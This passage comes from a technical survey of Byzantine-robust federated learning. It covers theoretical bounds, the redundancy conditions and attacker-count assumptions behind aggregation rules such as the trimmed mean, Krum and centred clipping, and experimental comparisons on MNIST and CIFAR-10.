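Allouah and colleagues also proved a matching upper bound for gradient descent without noise. With step size 1/ℓ and a rule for which κB² < 1,

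average of ‖∇L(x)‖² over T steps ≤ (κG² + 2ℓF₀/T)/(1 − κB²)

For a rule with the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the floor in this bound is only four times the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with exactly that coefficient. The trimmed mean reaches a floor of the right order, but its guarantee holds only up to a smaller fraction of attackers. Allouah and colleagues also left open whether attackers unavoidably slow training by the factor 1/(1 − κB²).

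Training also broke down early in an experiment. Ten honest workers, each with images of a single digit, trained a logistic regression while attackers reversed the signs of their gradients. Four standard rules, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers. This is consistent with a breakdown point below one half, but the failure of four rules doesn't prove that every algorithm would fail.

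Losses that are much steeper in some directions than in others can make the problem worse. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* bounds B² in the worst case by 2(ℓ/μ − 1). If ℓ/μ = 100, the bound is 198, which guarantees a breakdown point of only 0.5%. Accelerated methods, which reuse earlier steps to need fewer rounds, have stricter requirements. The paper's accelerated method needs κB² to be at most of order √(μ/ℓ), or about 0.1 in this example, while plain gradient descent needs κB² to be below 1.

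### What remains true when G² is zero

The lower-bound theorem assumes G² > 0, and its floor would vanish at G² = 0. The breakdown point would still exist, which we can see by making the middle group of the construction completely flat.

In an example with ten workers and at most one attacker, one worker sends x − z, another sends x, and eight send 0 at every x. If the worker sending x is the attacker, all nine honest gradients are zero at z, so z is a shared minimum. The average honest gradient is (x − z)/9, and the variance is eight times the square of this average, so B² = 8 and G² = 0. If the worker sending x − z is the attacker, the minimum is at 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, and z can be any number, so the error has no upper limit.

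The honest workers share a minimum here, but only one of them has data that show where it is. The only hospital that treats a rare disease would be in the same position if one parameter mattered only for its patients.

Gupta and Vaidya's condition of 2f-redundancy excludes such cases. As *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) explains, it requires the combined loss of every group of at least n − 2f honest workers to have the same minima. Since there are n − f honest workers, the server could then lose any f of them without changing the answer. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) restates the main result that exact recovery is possible if and only if this condition holds.

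Redundancy is enough because, if every worker sends its entire loss function, the server can find the honest workers' minima by search. It looks for a group of n − f workers in which every subgroup of n − 2f has the same minima as the whole group. By redundancy, the honest workers form such a group, so the search succeeds. Any group the server finds contains at least n − 2f honest workers. These have the same minima as all the honest workers combined, so the whole group does too.

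For convex losses with G² = 0, a small B² guarantees redundancy. Suppose the gradients of some n − 2f honest workers add up to zero at x. The other f honest gradients must then add up to (n − f)∇L(x). The variance is smallest when those f gradients are equal and the rest are zero, which gives

variance ≥ ((n − 2f)/f) · ‖∇L(x)‖²

If B² < (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n < 1/(2 + B²), this is possible only when ∇L(x) = 0, so x is also a minimum for all the honest workers. The breakdown point is therefore exact for convex losses when G² = 0. Recovery is always possible in principle when f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), but some problems make it impossible when f/n is at or above that value.

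Some problems can still be solved when B² is large. In the earlier model with an intercept, two records shared a minimum but B² was about 38. Suppose nine honest workers hold each record and there are two attackers. Any 16 honest workers include at least seven with each record, and the two records determine the model completely, so redundancy holds even though B² is far above the limit of 8 for 10% attackers.

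*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that redundancy holds trivially when all workers' data come from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, it holds if the data of any n − 2f honest workers are enough to solve the task. Noise can easily make the minima unequal, so researchers also use an approximate version of redundancy that allows the minima to differ by up to a distance ε. In the example with conflicting labels, where nine honest gradients are x − 3 and nine are x − 1, removing two workers can move the minimum from 2 to 1.875 or 2.125, so ε is 0.125, which is also the trimmed mean's error.

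Searching through groups of loss functions is impractical for large models, and practical algorithms need more than redundancy. For example, the gradient-based method in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) also requires a positive "fault-tolerance margin" that depends on the honest workers' losses.

### How far apart the proven conditions are

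The 2022 theorem whose bound has no error floor requires B² < 1/(60cδ). With 10% attackers and c = 4000, the constant proved for centred clipping, B² must be below 1/24,000. The breakdown point limits B² only to below 8, which is 192,000 times higher.

Staying below the low limit is enough to guarantee success, and staying below the high one is necessary for any guarantee based on B² and G² alone. Values between the two limits need not cause failure. In the example with gradients x − 3 and 4(x − 3), B² is 0.36, and the trimmed mean still reaches the minimum. The theorem does not strictly apply to centred clipping, which is not agnostic.

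Most of the gap comes from the large c. Since κ corresponds to 2cδ, the 2022 condition is κB² < 1/30, compared with κB² < 1 for gradients without noise. The table gives both limits for 20 workers and two attackers.

| Rule | Proven κ | Limit on B², 2022 theorem | Limit on B², no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, c = 4000 | 800 (as 2cδ) | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| Geometric median | 5.06 | 0.007 | 0.20 |
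| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Centred clipping, computed radius | 0.29 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.125 | 0.27 | 8 |

The computed radius achieves the figure given for it only if the rule starts from a good centre and runs for enough passes. Even with a perfect rule, the last two columns would still differ by the factor of 30 that comes from the 2022 proof.

Larger batches can help meet the condition by lowering B². For the linear regressions discussed earlier, Toso and colleagues prove that any fixed κ is small enough once each worker uses a large enough batch of fresh records. The required size grows with κ, but only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Larger batches do not remove the floor caused by differences between the workers' true parameters.

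### Separating attacker error from optimisation error

When heterogeneity sets a minimum error, faster training can reduce only the error above that minimum. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) treats the two parts separately. It measures error by the length of the average gradient and assumes that the variance between honest gradients never exceeds ζ². The part due to attackers is then at least of order √κ·ζ, however long training runs. Workers can make the rest, the optimisation error ε, arbitrarily small by computing enough gradients.

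For strongly convex losses, the number of gradients each honest worker must compute is at least of order

κσ²/ε² + σ²/((n − f)ε²) + √(ℓ/μ) · log(μR/ε)

where R is the starting distance from the minimum. As in the 2022 theorems, more honest workers lower the cost of averaging out noise (the middle term) but not the extra cost of attackers hiding in it (the first term).

To see where the first term comes from, suppose the gradient at the starting point has length 2ε. If each worker averages m noisy gradients, the honest variance is about σ²/m, so a rule with coefficient κ may have a squared error of κσ²/m. If this is at least 4ε², the rule is allowed to return 0 every time, which leaves the model at its starting point. So m must exceed κσ²/(4ε²). For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 2,100 gradients per worker with the trimmed mean's proven κ of 0.84, and about 310 with the lowest conceivable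 κ of 0.125.

These bounds apply to the worst rule with a given κ, whereas the 2022 lower bound holds for every algorithm. The 2025 result therefore limits what can be proved from κ alone, but a particular rule such as the trimmed mean might do better.

The same paper gives methods that match its lower bounds up to logarithmic factors for non-convex losses. For strongly convex losses, "optimal" is a looser description, because the upper bound on the attackers' part exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(ℓ/μ), or about ten when ℓ/μ = 100.

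### When a fixed threshold does as well

If the spread among honest workers settles at a positive level, an operator can in principle choose a fixed clipping radius that suits that level. The next example compares centred clipping at such a radius with the trimmed mean, for 18 honest workers and two attackers. Centred clipping uses its previous output as the centre, and the attackers always push in the same direction as hard as they can.

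Training stops when the output is zero, which means that the clipped gradients add up to zero. With conflicting labels and a radius τ long enough to leave honest gradients unchanged, this gives

9(x − 3) + 9(x − 1) + 2τ = 0, so x = 2 − τ/9

The table shows how far from the honest minimum training ends.

| Rule | Shared minimum: gradients x − 3 and 4(x − 3) | Conflicting labels: gradients x − 3 and x − 1 |
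|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0.125 |
| Fixed radius 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Fixed radius 1.125 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Fixed radius 10 | 0.44 | 1.11 |

With conflicting labels, a fixed radius of 1.125 does exactly as well as the trimmed mean, so the adaptive rule's only advantage is that nobody has to find the right radius. With a shared minimum, every fixed radius leaves some error, although an error of 0.02 may be too small to affect the model's predictions.

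A good radius can be hard to find because it depends on the scale of the vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues found that their rule of thumb for the radius generally worked well with a momentum weight of β = 0.9 but failed at β = 0.99 when attackers reversed their labels. They explain that the momentum vectors can then become very large, and differences between the workers' data dominate.

Persistent noise, from fresh batches at a fixed β or from privacy protection, has much the same effect as conflicting labels. An adaptive rule's error levels off when the spread among honest workers does, and a threshold fitted to that final spread can give an error of the same order.

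Early in training, a fixed threshold can even be more accurate, as in the previous section's one-parameter example, where the constant-error rule stayed ahead for five steps. For longer runs, the noise-free bound for a constant error E gives a rough idea of when the floor begins to matter. Its two terms, 2ℓF₀/T and E², are equal at

T = 2ℓF₀/E²

With ℓ = 1 and F₀ = 0.5, an error of 0.2 becomes the larger term after 25 rounds, but an error of 0.01 does so only after 10,000. In a run of 1,000 rounds, replacing a threshold that already limits the attackers' influence to 0.01 would therefore barely improve the bound.

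## What does it cost not to know the number of attackers?

The guarantees so far assume that the operator sets a rule for exactly the number of attackers present, f̂ = f. In practice the operator has to guess. If the guess is too low, the error can be unlimited. If it is too high, the error stays proportional to the honest workers' disagreement, but is larger than necessary and can be positive even when nobody attacks.

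### Which rules need the number

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not use the attacker number. Most other adaptive rules do:

| Rule | What f̂ determines |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | How many values to discard at each end |
| Krum, one-mean clustering | How many neighbours count towards a vector's score |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | How many vectors to average in each neighbourhood |
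| Bucketing | The largest safe group size |
| Centred clipping with a computed radius | Which distance becomes the radius |

Adding one of these steps to a median can make it more fragile. A median of 40 vectors withstands up to 19 attackers. If the operator expects four attackers and averages the vectors in groups of four, five attackers can break the median, because each can land in a different group and corrupt half of the ten averages.

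### Guessing too low

Chen, Zhang and Huang analysed both kinds of mistake in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. For low guesses, they use the trimmed mean as their example. Suppose all n − f honest workers send 0 and the f attackers send 1. The rule discards f̂ of the 1s and f̂ of the 0s, so f − f̂ of the attackers' values survive, and the result is

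(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂)

No finite κ exists because the error is nonzero even though the variance among the honest workers is zero. If the attackers send a million instead of 1, the error is a million times larger.

In the ten-worker example with honest values from 6 to 14, suppose both attackers send 1,000 but the operator has allowed for only one attacker. The trimmed mean then returns 134.25, instead of the 11.17 it would return if the operator had allowed for two.

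Krum can tolerate slightly more attackers than f̂, because it compares each vector with only n − f̂ − 2 others. But with ten workers and f̂ = 1, four attackers can defeat it. If six honest workers send 0, three attackers send 1,000 and the fourth sends 300, Krum selects the 300 because it has the lowest score. Multiplying all the attackers' values by any factor multiplies the error by the same factor.

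Guessing too few attackers can also ruin an entire training run. Chen and colleagues give every honest worker the same loss, x²/2, so the honest workers agree perfectly and share a minimum at 0. The attackers send a larger value in each round. With 25 workers, three attackers and a guess of f̂ = 2, one attacker's value survives the trimming each round. After t rounds the model is at least about t/21 away from the minimum, and it never converges, whatever the step size.

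### Guessing too high

If a rule has coefficient κ for f̂ attackers, its coefficient is still at most κ when f̂ overestimates the number present. The honest group then has more than n − f̂ members, and the guarantee covers every honest subgroup of size n − f̂. Averaging over these subgroups extends the guarantee to the whole group, because the subgroup means average to v̄ and the average variance within subgroups is at most the variance of the whole group.

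But the coefficient cannot fall as far as it could with a correct guess. Suppose the operator of 25 workers allows for ten attackers, and the server receives fifteen 0s and ten 1s. The ten 1s could all come from attackers, in which case the honest variance is zero, so the rule must return 0.

Now suppose there are only two attackers, and both sent 0. The 23 honest workers sent ten 1s and thirteen 0s. Their average is 10/23 and their variance is (10 · 13)/23². The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 10²/23². Dividing this by the variance gives

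κ ≥ 10/13

The same steps for any n, f and f̂ give an honest average of f̂/(n − f) and a variance of f̂(n − f − f̂)/(n − f)², so

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂)

With the correct guess f̂ = 2, the bound would have been only 2/21. The next table shows how it rises for 25 workers.

| Assumed attacker number f̂ | Lower bound on κ with two attackers | Lower bound on κ with no attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
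| 4 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 0.92 |

The last row describes any rule that withstands every minority of attackers. Even if nobody attacks, its squared error can be 12/13 of the honest variance.

Chen and colleagues also show that a known combination, nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, attains the order of the lower bound. They first extend the guarantee for Krum to high guesses, with a coefficient of 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂). They then prove that mixing turns any coefficient κ into at most 12f̂(κ + 1)/(n − f). Putting the two together gives

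κ ≤ 84f̂/(n − f − f̂)

The factor of 84 makes this bound a poor guide to actual errors. With 25 workers, two attackers and f̂ = 10, the bound on κ is about 65, whereas the bound for Krum without mixing is 10.6. The geometric median, which needs no guess of the number of attackers, has a proven bound of 4.8. No rule that withstands every minority can achieve a κ below 1.09 here, so when there are few attackers, the medians are already close to the best choice for an operator who knows nothing about their number.

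Operators sometimes have to deliberately overestimate the number of attackers. Suppose ten of 100 workers are attackers and the server picks 25 workers at random for each round. A round has 2.5 attackers on average, but about 7% of rounds have five or more. To make it likely that no round in a run of 1,000 has more attackers than assumed, the operator would have to set f̂ to about 7. In a typical round with three attackers, the lower bound on κ is then 0.47 instead of 0.16.

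### The effect on training

The same construction works for training. There are again 25 workers, with two attackers and f̂ = 10. Ten honest workers have the gradient x + 1, and the other thirteen have x. The attackers also send x, so they look honest. Fifteen of the 25 vectors are now identical, so the rule must return x, and training ends at 0. The honest minimum is at −10/23, or about −0.43. The error comes entirely from the operator's caution in setting f̂ to 10 when there are only two attackers.

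If the variance between honest gradients never exceeds ζ², Chen and colleagues show that for some losses the average squared gradient stays, in the long run, at or above

f̂ζ²/(n − f − f̂)

The corresponding excess loss is this floor divided by 2μ, where μ is the constant in the slope condition. They also prove an upper bound of 90κζ² on the long-run average squared gradient. With their combination of mixing and Krum, the two bounds have the same order but differ by a factor of 7,560. The results also cover workers that take several training steps on their own data before reporting to the server.

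These floors assume that the honest workers go on disagreeing. If their disagreement vanishes along with the average gradient (G² = 0), training without noise can still reach the minimum when κB² is below 1. Even for the best conceivable rule, this condition now requires

B² < (n − f − f̂)/f̂

With 25 workers and two attackers, the limit on heterogeneity is 10.5 if the guessed number of attackers, f̂, is 2, and 1.3 if it is 10. Guessing too high therefore makes the guarantee hold for less heterogeneity, but it does not necessarily create an error floor.

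### The cost when nobody attacks

In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved that a rule's worst-case error without attackers (f = 0) grows with the number of attackers it can withstand. They also proved a similar, tight lower bound for training. Chen and colleagues later generalised the f = 0 case.

The trimmed mean has a no-attack coefficient of exactly f̂/(n − f̂), so no rule with the same f̂ can have a better one. With 25 workers and f̂ = 2, this coefficient is 0.09. The coordinate-wise median has a coefficient of 12/13, because the median of 25 values is a trimmed mean that discards twelve at each end. The geometric median has a coefficient of 1.

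The median does worst when thirteen honest workers are at 0 and twelve are at 1. It returns 0, although the average is 0.48. A nearly even split like this could arise if two groups of hospitals used different equipment.

Batch noise can also slow training when a rule discards gradients. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) points out that Krum can need up to n times as many steps as plain averaging when there are no attackers, because it doesn't use all the workers' gradients. If the noise is independent across workers, averaging 25 gradients cuts the variance to 1/25, but Krum returns only one of them. Rules that average most of the vectors, such as the trimmed mean with a small f̂, keep most of this variance reduction.

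Chen and colleagues measured how wrong guesses about the number of attackers affect the trimmed mean with 16 workers. The workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so random guessing is 10% accurate. The workers held very different mixtures of classes in one setting and similar mixtures in another. Some runs had no attackers, and others had four that sent random noise.

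| f̂ | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Guessing too high lowered accuracy by up to 22 percentage points when the workers' data differed, but by only about two points when they were similar. Guessing too low ruined training in both settings, although the model still learned a little with f̂ = 3 and similar data, perhaps because random noise is a weak attack. A hostile value survives in a coordinate only if all four noise values fall on the same side of the honest ones, which happens in about one coordinate in eight. Coordinated attackers would all push in the same direction.

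With f̂ = 4 and different data, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none. A likely reason is that the rule always discards eight of the 16 values in each coordinate. Without attackers, all eight are honest, but with four attackers, up to four of them are noise.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) found much less sensitivity to the assumed level of corruption when estimating a single mean. With 20% of the data corrupted, most methods gave nearly the same error for assumed levels from 1% to 46%, although one did worse when the assumed level was too low. The examples behind the lower bounds depend on lopsided honest values. If the honest values are symmetric around their mean, removing the same number from each end hardly changes the average.

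### Why the spread is free and the number is not

A rule that withstands any minority of attackers can make an error even when nobody attacks. The trimmed mean still satisfies the agnostic definition, which requires the exact average at δ = 0, because that definition allows the rule to use δ.

For the thirteen 0s and twelve 1s, an operator who knows that nobody is attacking sets f̂ = 0, and the trimmed mean returns 0.48. An operator who allows for twelve attackers sets f̂ = 12, and it returns 0. Each answer is right under its own assumption, but a rule that isn't given f̂ has to return the same answer in both situations.

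Not knowing the spread does no comparable harm, because the trimmed mean reaches the best possible order, δρ², without using it, as long as the attacker fraction is clearly below one half.

A server that knows the spread can do without the attacker number instead. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general method. Applied here, the server computes the trimmed mean for every possible f̂. If V is a known limit on the honest variance and κ(f̂) is the proven coefficient, each result lies within a radius

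r(f̂) = √(κ(f̂) · V)

of the honest average, provided that f̂ is at least f. The server picks the smallest f̂ whose result is compatible with the results for all larger values, meaning that the distance between any two is at most the sum of their radii.

The result for the true f always passes this test, since it and all later results lie within their radii of the honest average, so the server stops at f or earlier. The result it picks is at most 2r(f) from the result for f, which is at most r(f) from the honest average. The error is therefore at most 3r(f), and the squared error is at most nine times the bound for a correct guess. A variant that looks for a point within all the radii reduces the error bound from 3r(f) to 2r(f), and Jain and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the factor of 2 in general.

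In the ten-worker example, the honest variance is 7.5. If both attackers send 1,000, the server obtains these results:

| f̂ | Trimmed mean | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 208 | 0 |
| 1 | 134.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.17 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 16.4 |

The first two results are too far from the others, so the server picks 11.17 without knowing that there are two attackers.

Like a fixed clipping radius, a fixed V does not adapt as the honest workers come to agree more closely. Suppose the honest values narrow to between 9.6 and 10.4 while the server keeps V = 7.5. If both attackers send 15, all five results are compatible, and the server picks the plain average, 11, which has an error of 1, compared with 0.12 for the trimmed mean with f̂ = 2. To benefit from the closer agreement, the server would need a new value of V in each round.

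Jain and colleagues also prove that no method can work without knowing either δ or the honest spread. In a version of their example with 100 workers, 90 send 0 and ten send 21. If everyone is honest, δ is zero and the server should return 2.1. If the ten are attackers, the honest spread is zero and the server should return 0. Allowing a fixed extra error of 1 does not help, because no number is within 1 of both 0 and 2.1. A larger fixed allowance fails in the same way if the ten workers send proportionally larger values.

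| What the rule knows | Order of the best guaranteed squared error |
|---|---|
| δ and ρ² | δρ² |
| Only δ | δρ² |
| Only ρ² | δρ² |
| Neither | ρ², even when δ = 0 |

The table is for attacker fractions clearly below one half, where the medians achieve the order in the last row.

### Estimating the number or learning the weights

Some recent methods estimate the number of attackers, f, from the updates. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) presents ArKrum, which first filters out extreme updates and then estimates f separately from each worker's point of view, using sums of squared errors. Finally, it averages the n − f̂ updates closest to the one with the lowest Krum score.

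An estimate of the number of attackers can work when the attackers' values are far from the honest workers' values. It cannot always be right, because thirteen 0s and twelve 1s could come from 25 honest workers or from thirteen honest workers and twelve attackers.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedLAW, a method in which the server learns how much weight to give each worker. In each round, the server makes a trial update and sends the resulting model to the workers, who return their losses and new gradients. The server then raises the weights of workers whose gradients fit the common direction of descent and whose reported losses are low. This takes two exchanges of messages per round.

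FedLAW still needs an assumed number of attackers, f̂. The server limits how many workers may have a positive weight and how large each weight may be. The proof sets these limits to n − f̂ and 1/(n − f̂), which forces all included workers to have equal weights, so the server learns only which f̂ workers to exclude. The proof also assumes that no attacker's vector is longer than the longest honest one. Parsa and colleagues propose to enforce this by clipping vectors at a fixed length, but choosing that length also requires knowledge of the honest vectors.

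The FedLAW experiments used 200 workers. On CIFAR-10, when the workers' data differed moderately and 40% of workers were attackers that reversed their labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. When the data differed more and the attackers reversed their gradients, FedLAW led by about three percentage points.

A server can also use outside information. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose BR-DRAG, in which the server keeps a small, vetted dataset. The server computes a trusted direction from these data and turns each worker's update towards it, turning it more the further it points from that direction. Convergence then does not depend on the usual limit on the share of attackers.

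The checked data give the server information that it cannot get from the workers' vectors, so the impossibility results do not apply. But the server must be allowed to hold such data, and Chen and colleagues note that holding them can raise privacy concerns when they resemble the workers' own records. The data must also represent all the honest workers. If only one hospital treats a rare disease and the data contain no cases of it, the trusted direction will pull that hospital's updates towards everyone else's.

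## What have experiments shown?

Early experiments seemed to contradict the theory, because centred clipping with a fixed radius, which does not adapt to the spread among honest workers, did better than most rules that do. It failed in later tests with stronger attacks, but adaptive rules also failed in some of those tests. Nearly all of these studies report the trained model's accuracy rather than the distance between the rule's output and the honest workers' average, so they test the value of adapting only indirectly.

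### What the attackers send

Most studies use the same few attacks. The table describes them for 25 workers, five of whom are attackers, at the strengths Karimireddy and colleagues used in 2022.

| Attack | What each attacker sends | Effect on the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | A gradient computed with wrong labels (digit y becomes 9 − y) | Depends on the data |
| Sign flipping | The negative of its gradient | Shrinks to about 60% of the honest average |
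| Inner product manipulation | The honest average times −0.1 | Shrinks to 78% of the honest average |
| "A little is enough" | The honest average minus about 0.25 standard deviations in every coordinate | Shifts by 0.05 standard deviations in every coordinate |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest worker's vector | The copied worker gets 24% of the weight instead of 5% |

At these strengths, sign flipping and inner product manipulation only slow training when the server uses the plain average, because the average still points in roughly the right direction. The "A little is enough" attack relies on repeating its small push every round.

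### CIFAR-10 in 2021

Karimireddy and colleagues tested centred clipping on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Twenty-five workers trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, for 100 passes through the data. Five workers were attackers, or eleven when the attack was inner product manipulation.

Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack. Worker momentum improved most results, and stronger momentum made training more stable. With momentum, centred clipping had the best accuracy in almost every test, and under the two attacks that hide in noise it came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. This fits the theory of worker momentum.

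To test how much the clipping radius matters, the same study tried τ = 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three or five passes per round and no momentum. The final accuracy was good for every combination.

This stability is better evidence about the attacks than about the radius. The worst-case influence of attackers is δτ, so with 20% attackers the limit rises from 0.02 at the shortest radius to 200 at the longest. But unless the gradients were extremely long, a radius of 1,000 left every vector unchanged, which made the rule a plain average. Even with eleven attackers among 25 workers, inner product manipulation reverses the plain average only if each attacker sends a vector more than 14/11, or about 1.27, times as long as the honest average.

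A further test had no attackers. Sixteen workers trained on MNIST digits with a batch size of one, and each digit was half as common as the one before. The median and the geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. The medians failed because they favour middle values, not because they adapt to the spread, since the trimmed mean also adapts to it.

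### MNIST split by digit in 2022

In their 2022 tests, Karimireddy and colleagues gave honest workers different digits. The first test had no attackers and ran for 4,500 rounds, with the most common digit about 500 times as frequent as the rarest. The paper reports 20 workers for this test in one place and 24 in another. The second was the copying test from the first section, with five attackers among 25 workers, equally common digits and 600 rounds. Neither test used momentum, so they set the clipping radius τ to 10, following their rule of thumb.

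The table shows the accuracy in per cent for each rule on its own and after bucketing in groups of two.

| Rule | No attackers, alone | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack, alone | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
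| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Bucketing recovered most of the accuracy that the geometric median had lost and raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy by about 15 percentage points in both tests. Krum remained far behind under the mimic attack.

In a separate test with label flipping, Krum without bucketing selected an attacker's vector in almost every round. With bucketing in groups of two or three, it chose much more evenly among the workers. The attackers in these experiments had access to the whole dataset, while each honest worker held only a narrow range of digits, which probably made the attackers' vectors look more typical than any honest worker's.

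Karimireddy and colleagues also ran all five attacks from the first table with and without momentum. Bucketing helped almost every rule against almost every attack, and centred clipping again came closest to the accuracy of training without attackers. They recommend centred clipping based on these results.

### Why a rule that does not adapt did best

In the table, centred clipping never beat the plain average by more than 0.03 percentage points, and it did slightly worse against the mimic attack. The radius of 10 was probably large enough that the server rarely shortened a vector, so the rule behaved almost like averaging.

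Both tests favour rules that stay close to the plain average. When there are no attackers, the plain average is what the server should compute. When attackers copy an honest worker, a rule that favours values near the middle worsens the imbalance this creates. Wang and colleagues similarly note that the inner product manipulation of 2022 was so mild that a plain average could withstand it.

An attack aimed at centred clipping would send distant vectors in the same direction every round. With 20% attackers and τ = 10, this can move the output by up to 2. Inner product manipulation at the 2022 strength changes the average by 22% of the honest average's length, so it does as much harm only when that length is about 9. Other researchers have since designed attacks specifically against centred clipping.

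The short runs may also have helped, because an error floor matters mainly late in training, when the honest gradients have become small. Most of the 2022 tests with attackers lasted 600 rounds. But short runs can't explain the results on CIFAR-10, where training lasted thousands of rounds.

MNIST is also an easy task, and accuracy is a coarse measure. Accuracy changes only when the model's top choice for some image changes, so the model can stop some distance from the honest minimum without making more mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but none of the tests separates it from the others.

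The resemblance between centred clipping and averaging has the strongest support, because both fail in later tests with stronger attacks. The early results do not contradict the theory. The theory gives an upper limit on the damage from the worst possible attack, and the attacks in the early tests were far from the worst for centred clipping.

### Up to 80 attackers among 200 workers

Parsa and colleagues compared their method FedLAW, which learns how much weight to give each worker, with eleven other methods. On MNIST, 200 workers trained a small fully connected network for 200 rounds. The workers were in ten groups of 20, one for each digit. Each training image went to the group for its digit with probability q and otherwise to one of the other groups.

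When 40% of the workers were attackers, they filled four whole groups instead of being scattered at random. They therefore held 73% of the images of each of the four corresponding digits at q = 0.6 and 93% at q = 0.9. The few honest workers with the remaining images were easy to mistake for outliers.

Parsa and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose between radii of 0.1 and 10 for centred clipping. The table shows accuracy in per cent when 40% of workers are attackers.

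| Rule | Label flipping, q = 0.6 | Sign flipping, q = 0.6 | "A little is enough", q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.7 | 10.0 | 84.2 |
| Centred clipping | 72.7 | 10.0 | 81.6 |
| Geometric median | 89.9 | 60.9 | 55.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.3 | 83.9 | 56.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 90.1 | 84.4 | 56.7 |
| FedLAW | 92.2 | 91.6 | 70.1 |

Chance accuracy is 10%. Centred clipping scores close to the plain average in all three columns, including the last, where the two beat every other rule in the table. The pattern also holds for label flipping, where centred clipping scored 0.2 to 5 percentage points below the plain average in all eight combinations of q and attacker fraction.

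Centred clipping did much worse in some settings. Under an attack that combined reversed gradients with random model parameters, with q = 0.9 and 40% attackers, it fell to 10% while the plain average kept 68%. The server starts each clipping step from its previous output, so an early error may have carried over into later rounds, but the study does not test this.

The adaptive rules had a clear advantage against label flipping and sign flipping but lost it under the "a little is enough" attack. In that attack, the hostile vectors lie inside the spread of the honest ones, and honest workers with rare digits lie far from the middle, so adapting to the spread offers little protection when it is large.

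All the standard rules did worse on CIFAR-10. With label flipping at q = 0.6, raising the attacker fraction from 10% to 40% lowered the accuracy of centred clipping from 72% to 40% and that of the trimmed mean from 73% to 51%. FedLAW's accuracy fell only from 75% to 71%.

The study is a limited test of fixed radii because its largest attacker fraction is four times what the 2021 theorem for centred clipping covers, and its two candidate radii differ by a factor of 100. A radius between them might have done better.

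### Clipping distant vectors or discarding them

Wang and colleagues compared the Huber rule, which they prove equivalent to centred clipping, with their truncated-quadratic rule, which ignores vectors beyond the radius. Twenty workers trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 1,500 rounds with a momentum weight of 0.99. The researchers distributed half of the data at random and the other half sorted by digit. The table shows percentage accuracy with six attackers.

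| Rule | "A little is enough" | Mimic | Inner product manipulation | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 92.3 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 50.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 92.8 | 94.0 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92.7 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 91.1 |
| Geometric median | 92.3 | 94.2 | 91.1 | 9.6 |
| Huber | 95.1 | 96.3 | 80.2 | 9.8 |
| Truncated-quadratic | 93.4 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 95.4 |

Inner product manipulation was much stronger here than in 2022. With n workers, f of them attackers, each attacker sent a vector 3(n − f)/f times as long as the honest average, or seven times as long for the values of n and f used here.

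The Huber rule did better than the truncated-quadratic rule against the two attacks that stay close to the honest vectors, but it failed completely against sign flipping. The geometric median, which adapts to the spread, also failed completely against sign flipping. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, because with six attackers among 20 workers, its proven κ is about 12. Even training without noise is then sure to reach the minimum only if B² is below 0.08, and B² may well be higher when workers have different digits.

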